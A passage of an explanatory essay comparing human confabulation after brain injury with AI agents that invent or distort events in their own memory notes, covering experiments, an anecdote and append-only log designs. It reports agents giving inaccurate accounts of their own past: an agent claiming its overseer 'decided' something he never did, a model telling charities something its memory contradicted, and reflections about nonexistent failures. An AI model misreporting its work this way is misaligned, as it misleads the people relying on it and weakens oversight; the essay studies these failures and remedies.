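These are distortions, since somebody did mention a promotion. Kwon built the scenarios by hand, so the percentages don't estimate how often this happens in real use. Most of the models are also fairly old, and a newer one, GPT-5.4, wrongly gave access on only 5% of requests when the claim was hearsay. But even a careful reader can't account for a doubt that the memory product has deleted.

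Storing remarks word for word only partly solved the problem. Sonnet 4.6 responded to the tentative wording by leaving the decision to a human, but the other four models granted as much access as they had with mem0. This may be because the stored remark, that a user "noted" the promotion, is barely tentative. Kwon got better results by telling the model that writes the entries to preserve doubts, which cut wrongful access from 45% to 10% without weakening firm statements.

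Giving the models a second source was the most effective measure. Three of them made no mistakes and left no decisions to a human when they could also see an official directory listing Alice as a viewer. For claims about an agent's own past, the execution record could be the second source. However, the directory in Kwon's test was always right, and an agent has to know which part of its record to trust.

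### Rewriting correct lessons

A memory can also go bad when everything that goes into it is correct. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, studied agents that write down general lessons from problems they have solved and revise them as they go. Their clearest experiment used 19 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI family, all of which GPT-5.4 could solve without any notes. The model received the correct solutions and updated its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round it could solve only about 54% of the same puzzles. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the results section gives it as the success rate.)

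When GPT-5.4 instead wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle. The solutions were the same, so the repeated updating must have caused the damage. Zhang and colleagues suggest that later rewrites build on early mistakes. They also found that lessons lost the conditions under which they applied, much as the claim about Alice's promotion lost its "maybe".

The team repeated the experiment ten times on a larger set of 33 puzzles.

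| | Average success per attempt | Puzzles solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 58.5% | 33 of 33 |
| After one round of updates | 55.1% | 22 of 33 |
| After ten rounds | 38.5% | 20 of 33 |

The fall from 33 to 22 is probably less serious than it looks. The set contained only puzzles that the model had solved without notes, and it solved them on little more than half of its attempts, so it might have missed a few in ten new runs anyway. But that can't explain why average success fell from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first round and the tenth.

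Newer models had the same problem even when they could freely inspect, revise and delete their notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes, rose to 80% and ended at 68% after 400 steps. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and then fell to 18%. Claude Sonnet 5 peaked at 58% and ended at 48%, still above its 40% without notes.

Agents that could keep the original solutions were about twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite everything as lessons. The agents with the choice mostly kept the originals.

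This is strong evidence that repeated rewriting can spoil an agent's notes. It is only indirect evidence about invented events, because the notes contained advice on coloured-grid puzzles rather than records of what had happened, and Zhang's team measured whether the advice helped.

### Sound examples in the wrong place

*Beyond the Shadows of Plato's Cave* (Tran, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses "false memory" in yet another sense, for a memory that was right where the agent acquired it but misleads the agent somewhere else, even though nobody has invented or rewritten it. The habits of a driver from the United States, for example, are misleading on a British road.

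In one experiment, Llama-3B, a small model, received six film reviews with the correct verdicts. Every positive review carried the mark "[!]". The model then had to judge a negative review with the same mark. If it called the review positive, it had learned to rely on the mark.

Tran's team tried to detect such errors before the model answered, using shifts in its internal activity between the stored reviews and the new one. They measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen faulty case would score higher than a randomly chosen sound one, where 50% is no better than guessing. Their method scored between 76.2% and 96.6% across four kinds of test. The model's confidence in its answer scored between 49.9% and 68.1%, so it was a weak sign of whether the model had used its memory properly.

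In a related test with maths problems, the model made more of these errors when it was given more misleading examples. An invented entry repeated in several notes might have a similar effect, but Tran's team did not test that. Their method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

### "Phil decided"

None of these three papers starts with an event that an agent invented about its own work. For that, there are mainly anecdotes.

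*The decision was mine, except I never made it* (Ward, 2026) gives a clear example. Philip Ward runs a group of agents that write software and save documents for later agents to read. While watching one of them reason, he saw a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Ward had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. The agent knew only that some earlier agent had written the decision down. Ward corrected the agent, and it fixed the document.

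He says this has happened a few times and believes each decision began as a hallucination. But he didn't trace this one to its origin, so an earlier agent may have misread something he really said.

Ward thinks using his name made things worse, because agents question a human's decision less than they question an ordinary claim. Kwon's results can't settle this, since the models in that test already obeyed flat statements as fully as they could. But Ward's explanation is plausible, and the deference is not foolish in itself, since Ward is the authority on his own decisions and an agent that kept asking him to confirm them would be tiresome to work with.

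He caught the mistake only because he happened to be reading at the time, and he was the only person who could tell at a glance that the entry was false.

### Copies and records

A patient's false memory can last only if their damaged memory retains it. Dalla Barba's patients often gave the same kinds of false answers a year later, but they may have produced them afresh from the same habits. But unless somebody edits an agent's note, the agent will read exactly the same words a year later, without the vagueness that might make a person question an old memory.

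A note can also spread in ways that a memory cannot. Mrs. B could tell another patient about the reception she thought she was giving, but that patient would remember hearing about it from her. Ward's agent found a decision with no record of who wrote it. If an agent copies a false line into a second file, deleting the line from the first file leaves the copy in place. And if ten agents agree about a call, they may all have read the same sentence.

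Exact copies of an invented entry are easy to find. If the software keeps old versions and records who wrote them, a developer can search every file for a phrase such as "4% discount", sort the results by date and see which entry came first. Nobody can trace a patient's story this way, because the first telling may have gone unheard.

The developer can then compare the earliest entry with the execution record. By then the record will contain a genuine email to the supplier that mentions the agreed discount, but the email shows only that the agent had read its note. To find out whether there was a call, the developer has to check what the agent did on Tuesday.

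## Correcting false accounts in patients and agents

A developer who finds a false entry in an agent's notes can quickly delete it. There is no equivalent way to remove a patient's false memory, but many patients stop confabulating, some without any treatment.

### Recovery without treatment

In *Confabulation: What is associated with its rise and fall?*, Bajo, Fleminger and colleagues (2017) followed 24 confabulating patients for nine months. They also tested six healthy people and 11 amnesic patients who did not confabulate. As a group, the confabulating patients gave fewer false answers to Dalla Barba's questions over that time.

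The patients who confabulated most at the start tended to have the poorest memories of their own lives. They also made more errors on tests of executive function, especially when estimating something, such as how fast a horse can gallop. Few people know the answer, so they have to come up with a figure and reject it if it is absurd, which is a lot like checking a memory. Patients who improved on these measures also tended to confabulate less.

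The confabulating patients were more elated than the other amnesic patients and less aware of their difficulties. But neither mood nor awareness was related to how badly they confabulated or how much they improved.

Their temporal confusion scores fell over the same months but did not closely track their false answers. Schnider reports a much closer link from an earlier study by his group, in which each patient's recovery on the picture task predicted the end of their confabulation and disorientation. The two findings may not conflict, because Bajo's team counted false answers to interview questions, whereas Schnider studies patients who act on their confabulations. Nahum and colleagues also found that temporal confusion did not help predict false answers. Still, two things that both improve after a brain injury will look related even if neither causes the other, so Schnider's result only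 moderately supports reality filtering.

Recovery time varies widely. Kopelman's secretary stopped confabulating within a month, while C, the whisky drinker, confabulated throughout his stay of about 12 weeks. Other patients have confabulated for more than a year. A patient's improvement during treatment may therefore have nothing to do with the treatment.

### Clickers and diaries

Most of the evidence on treatment comes from single patients. Brooks (2022), in *Exploring the clinical management of confabulation within neuropsychology services*, found 13 studies of psychological and social treatments, with 132 participants. Ten of the 13 were case studies. Two studies met more than three-quarters of the criteria on a standard quality checklist, and four met fewer than half. Francis, MacCallum and Pierce (2022), in *Interventions for confabulation*, found 11 studies and ten kinds of treatment.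 Most of the treatments reduced or ended the confabulation, but most of the studies were of poor quality. Clinicians are more likely to write up a patient who got better, so the real success rate is probably lower than the published one.

A 42-year-old man still had delusional confabulations six years after an ACoA aneurysm burst. Dayus and van den Broek (2000) suspected that he both confabulated and swore because he wasn't monitoring what he said. They trained him to monitor his swearing. In interviews about familiar topics, he pressed a clicker whenever he noticed himself swearing, while a therapist kept a separate count. He earned praise if his count came within 25% of the therapist's, and later within 10%. According to Brooks, his delusional outbursts fell from an average of 5.65 a day to 0.15.

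After six years, the patient is unlikely to have recovered by coincidence during a few months of training. The case suggests that some patients can learn to monitor themselves, even when the training targets something else. But the therapists counted only his outbursts, so he may have learned to keep quiet about things he still believed. He was also receiving drug treatment.

Other clinicians gave patients something to check their memories against. Burgess and McNeil (1999) had a 51-year-old man keep a diary and use it to test his beliefs, with prompts from his family. After five weeks he could check a confabulation against the facts, and he no longer acted on it or argued with his wife about it. Fish and Forrester (2018) taught a 24-year-old to investigate his memories in the style of Sherlock Holmes, using a checklist. Over 18 weeks he became less confused and less distressed, and he and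 his family reported fewer confabulations.

A patient who confabulates may record false events in a diary. In 2002 Del Grosso and colleagues used such errors to treat a 53-year-old woman who had survived encephalitis. They compared the confabulations in her diary with what had really happened and confronted her with the differences. She improved, though it took 76 sessions and she was having other rehabilitation at the same time. Many patients can't use a diary. Some can't write or see well enough, and others see no point in one because they don't think anything is wrong with their memory.

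### Nine sessions in Granada

Mónica Triviño and colleagues designed a shorter treatment and tested it on 20 patients at a hospital in Granada. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* describes the trial. All the patients had been confabulating for at least three months and acted on their false beliefs. Most had started confabulating after a stroke or a head injury.

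In each session a patient learned 12 items, such as pictures, news stories or events from the patient's own life, and recalled them immediately and again ten minutes later. The therapist then corrected every error and showed the original material again, so that the patient had no reason to doubt the correction. She also told patients to think before answering and that giving no answer was better than guessing. Ten patients had nine sessions over three weeks, while the other ten waited.

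| Average number per patient | Treated, before | Treated, after | Waiting, before | Waiting, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confabulations | 30.0 | 8.1 | 29.9 | 35.5 |
| Correct answers | 22.0 | 42.6 | 20.9 | 22.0 |
| No answer | 26.3 | 22.3 | 29.5 | 19.2 |

The treated patients gave about 52 answers before treatment and 51 after it, but the share that were false fell from 58% to 16%, so they had not improved simply by saying less. When five of the waiting patients later had the treatment, they improved too, to an average of 11.0 confabulations.

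Relatives and therapists reported that the change also extended to daily life. Only one of the ten treated patients still acted on false beliefs, and only occasionally, whereas all ten patients waiting for treatment still did.

The trial has serious weaknesses. Triviño and colleagues did not assign patients at random. At first they allocated patients in sequence, and later they put those from the city of Granada on the waiting list and treated those from elsewhere immediately. The therapist knew who was in which group. The team analysed the results from the first 12 patients before recruiting the rest, and registered the trial only when it had the final results. The claim that the benefit lasted beyond 18 months is based on one patient.

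Even so, these faults probably can't explain a difference this large. It is less clear which part of the treatment worked, because the waiting patients got no extra time with a therapist, no correction and no advice to think first. Practice at this kind of task may also have helped, since the treated patients' recall of ordinary word lists hardly improved. Both groups saw the same material in the first and final tests, so the repetition can't explain the difference between them.

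The Granada trial excluded people with a history of alcohol abuse, which ruled out most Korsakoff patients. Rensen and colleagues treated such patients in 2019 in nearly the opposite way. Carers taught them two everyday tasks while preventing mistakes, avoided questions and confrontation, and supplied the correct information. Brooks reports that provoked confabulation fell only in the treated group, while spontaneous confabulation did not change in either group. Giving patients the right answer early may stop them from producing a wrong one, while correcting a belief they already act on may require showing them contrary evidence. The two trials differed in too many other ways to settle this.

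### An agent that wrote about a tomato

Agents can also try to learn from their mistakes by writing themselves advice. In a method called Reflexion, the model writes a short reflection after each failed attempt at a task, and the software adds it to the context for the next attempt. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) examines what happens when the reflection is wrong.

The main evidence comes from old logs of gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations out of date. The model was playing ALFWorld, a text game set in a house, where a typical task is to cool a mug and put it in the coffee machine. After a failure, the game restarts and restates the task. The agent needed more than one attempt on 50 of the 134 tasks, and so wrote at least one reflection for each of those 50.

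To find agents that were stuck, Dixit and colleagues measured how often an agent repeated itself. If its memory $M$ contains the reflections $r_0, r_1, \dots, r_n$, the Reflection Repetition Rate is

$$\text{RRR} = \frac{|\{r_i : i \ge 1,\ \exists j < i,\ \text{sim}(r_i, r_j) \ge 0.85\}|}{|M| - 1}$$

The function sim compares the wording of two reflections and gives 1 if they are identical. The numerator counts the reflections that nearly copy an earlier one, and the denominator is the number of reflections after the first.

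Suppose an agent has failed five times. Its second and third reflections nearly copy the first, its fourth is new, and its fifth nearly copies the fourth. Three of the four later reflections are repeats, so the rate is 0.75. In the study, a memory counts as "frozen" if the rate is 0.5 or more.

By this measure, 16 of the 50 memories were frozen. The tasks with frozen memories took an average of 7.6 attempts, compared with 1.5 for the others. None of the 121 reflections in the frozen memories named the task's object. For the task with the mug and the coffee machine, all 14 reflections were about a tomato and a microwave.

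The study uses a crude test, counting a reflection as confabulated if it leaves out the right object. This would include "I should search the kitchen first", which contains no false claim about the past, but miss "I failed because the mug was broken", even if the mug was fine. Repetition is no better as a sign of falsehood. A later model, gpt-4o-mini, named the right object in all 142 of its reflections on the same 16 tasks and still had an average repetition rate of 0.53.

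### Three repairs

Dixit's team tried three repairs on the 16 tasks, allowing ten attempts at each.

| Condition | Tasks solved | Reflections naming the right object | Repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 0 in the summary, 12 in the task-by-task results | 0% | 0.64 |
| Memory wiped before each attempt | 2 | No reflections | No reflections |
| Reflection must quote the failed step | 2 | Not reported | Not reported |
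| Program extracts the failures | 3 | 86% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary reflections, gpt-4o-mini | 2 | 100% | 0.53 |

Wiping the agent's memory gave the clearest evidence that its notes did harm. Without notes, it solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken seven and eight attempts with them. It failed the other 14 tasks even without notes, so bad notes can't have been its only problem on those.

The second repair was an instruction to quote the exact step that had failed, explain the cause and then make a plan. With it, the model solved the same two tasks as with wiping.

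For the third, a program searched the log for actions that had produced the response "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent kept repeating, and added them to the prompt for the next reflection. The agent then solved one more task, which required examining a mug under a desk lamp. It had been following a search route from a different room layout, and the list of failures apparently led it to look for another lamp.

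One extra task out of 16 could easily be luck. The rise from 0% to 86% is much larger, but the new prompt also restated the task and told the model to name the exact objects, so the model was likely to mention them anyway.

A bigger problem is that the study's summary doesn't seem to match its task-by-task figures. According to the summary, none of the original runs solved a task within ten attempts, but the figures range from 2 to 14, and 12 of them are below ten. They add up to 121, the same as the number of reflections, as we would expect if the agent wrote one reflection per failure and eventually solved every task. If so, it solved 12 tasks within ten attempts with its supposedly false notes and only two without any notes. This doesn't show that false notes help, because the old and new runs may have used different versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, but it removes the baseline that the repairs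 were supposed to improve on.

It is also hard to see how an agent could write only about a tomato and then succeed with a mug. One possible explanation is that the study matched its logs to the wrong game folders. It took the correct object for each game from the folder's name, so this error could explain the score of 0 out of 121. The study doesn't report checking for it.

Results from other kinds of task have similar problems. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, the study classes 46 of 100 memories as frozen and gives an average repetition rate of 0.059. Both can't be right under its own definition, since 46 memories at 0.5 or above would make the average at least

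$$0.46 \times 0.5 = 0.23$$

In the text, 5.9% is instead how often the agent corrected a wrong answer. On four programming problems, the program's extracts cut repetition from 0.59 to 0.44, but the agent still solved two of the four. The text and the table are also inconsistent about whether it solved one of the four problems.

The study's general point is still plausible. An agent that is told only "failed" has to guess why, and once the guess is in its notes, it soon looks like a finding. In programming, where the agent could see which test had failed, only 17% of the memories were frozen, compared with 32% to 82% in tasks where it was told only pass or fail, though the tasks also differed in other ways. Newer models may still have the general difficulty, since repeated rewriting also damaged the puzzle notes of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues.

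### Records that the model cannot rewrite

The program in *Honest Lying* could find failures because the game kept a log that the model did not write. Several recent designs build the agent around such a log instead of treating it as a by-product.

*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes one such system, ActiveGraph. The software records every instruction, model reply, tool call and result as an event in a log, and it can add events but never change old ones. Each event has a number, a time, the name of whatever produced it and usually a pointer to the event that caused it. The software builds the agent's working memory, a set of objects and links, from this log and can rebuild the memory if it is damaged.

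In Nakajima's demonstration, the system researched three companies and wrote a memo on each. The run produced 671 events, including 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, along with 25 claims and 25 pieces of evidence. One claim, that a company's quarterly revenue grew by 28%, has links to the question it addresses, its source document and the evidence for it, so a reader who doubts the figure can trace it.

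The demonstration used stored model replies, so anyone who repeats it gets an identical log. It shows that the record-keeping works. Nakajima says the paper doesn't measure whether agents do their tasks better. It also doesn't measure whether they invent fewer events. Rebuilding the memory takes longer as the log grows, and the system can't yet shorten an old log.

Links to sources can expose invented events in an agent's log. "Spoke with supplier Tuesday" should link to a call, and a program can reject the line if there is no call to link to. A link doesn't prove that the entry is accurate, though. If the model misreads a document, the log will preserve the misreading along with a link to the document. A program also can't so easily tell whether the supplier agreed to 4%, because someone has to read or listen to what was said.

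It also matters who can write to the log and when. In *L3M* (2026), the log is the agent's only memory of its sessions, and only one component writes to it. The model and the tools can only submit their output to that component. *LogAct* (2026) requires an agent to log each command it intends to carry out, together with enough votes in favour, before it acts. After a crash, the agent can then see what it was doing. But "call the supplier" in such a log records only an intention, and a reader may mistake the plan for a completed call, so the log also needs an entry for the result.

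Gaps are harder to record than events. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (2026) describes a ledger that lets an agent prove that something did not happen, within the part of the system that the ledger monitors. More simply, the software could write "No record" wherever the log is empty. For the missing Wednesday, the agent's notes might then look like this.

| Day | Entry | Kind of entry | What it links to |
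|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | Copied tables 3 and 4, ran the checks | Event | The tool calls and their results |
| Wednesday | No record | Written by the software | An empty log; server offline |
| Wednesday | Tables 5 and 6 probably copied | Inference | Both tables present on Thursday morning |
| Thursday | Copied tables 7 and 8, ran the checks | Event | The tool calls and their results |

A model that has learned in training to avoid blanks would no longer have one to fill, and it would have to contradict a line in the notes to invent a routine Wednesday. This should make invention rarer, though that is a prediction. An experimenter could test it by giving the same model the notes with and without the line.

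The ledger covers only the agent's actions. "No record" for Wednesday correctly means that the agent did nothing that day. It would be wrong to conclude that nobody copied tables 5 and 6, because an engineer copied them by hand, which the agent's log could not register.

### Trying harder or looking it up

One way to correct a false account is to ask whoever gave it to check more carefully. Another is to supply outside evidence. The Granada trial did both at once, so it can't show which helped.

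Effort alone may not be enough. Ciaramelli's patients made fewer false recognitions when a second task distracted them, but they should have made more if careful thought prevented these errors. When Wang and colleagues warned language models about inserted text, the models also classified more of their own words as not theirs. Even the man with the clicker didn't rely on effort alone, since he learned by comparing his count with a therapist's accurate one.

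But outside evidence helps only if someone consults it. A patient who trusts his memory has no reason to open his diary. In eight of the 13 studies Brooks reviewed, staff or relatives had to prompt patients to use what they had learned. Telling an agent to consult its record "when unsure" won't help much either, because a false note rarely makes it unsure.

Software could prompt the agent with evidence from the log. Checking every sentence would be slow, but the software could check only before the occasional action where a mistake would be serious. Before the agent sends a contract that mentions a call, or deletes the old copies of tables 5 and 6, a program could look up the call or the checks in the log and put the result into the agent's context.

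The agent then has to accept the result. When HW was told that he had been married for over 30 years, he only found it strange. Triviño and colleagues suggest that relatives often fail to correct patients because they rarely have conclusive proof and patients may trust them less than they trust a therapist. Patients can also explain the correction away with a secondary confabulation. In the therapy sessions, the original picture was on the screen, so patients had little to explain away.

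Agents can ignore good evidence too. Claude Opus 4.1 had Heifer's refusal in its memory file and still told charities that Heifer was using the tool. But three of the models in Kwon's experiment made no mistakes once they could see an official directory. That is the most direct measurement so far of the effect of a second source, though it concerned a user's access rights rather than the agent's own past.

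Unlike that directory, an agent's log can be incomplete. An agent that finds no record of a call might reason that the call was made somewhere the log doesn't cover, and sometimes that will be true. The developer therefore has to tell the agent which source to trust for each kind of question. The log of its tool calls should override any note about whether the agent ran a check. If the question is whether an engineer ran one, the agent should ask the engineer.

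At home, the treated patients in Granada confabulated less about things the therapist had never mentioned, so the sessions had changed something in the patients themselves. Correcting an agent's entry for Wednesday, however, changes only that entry, so the same model will face the same kind of gap the next time the server goes down and will need the log again.
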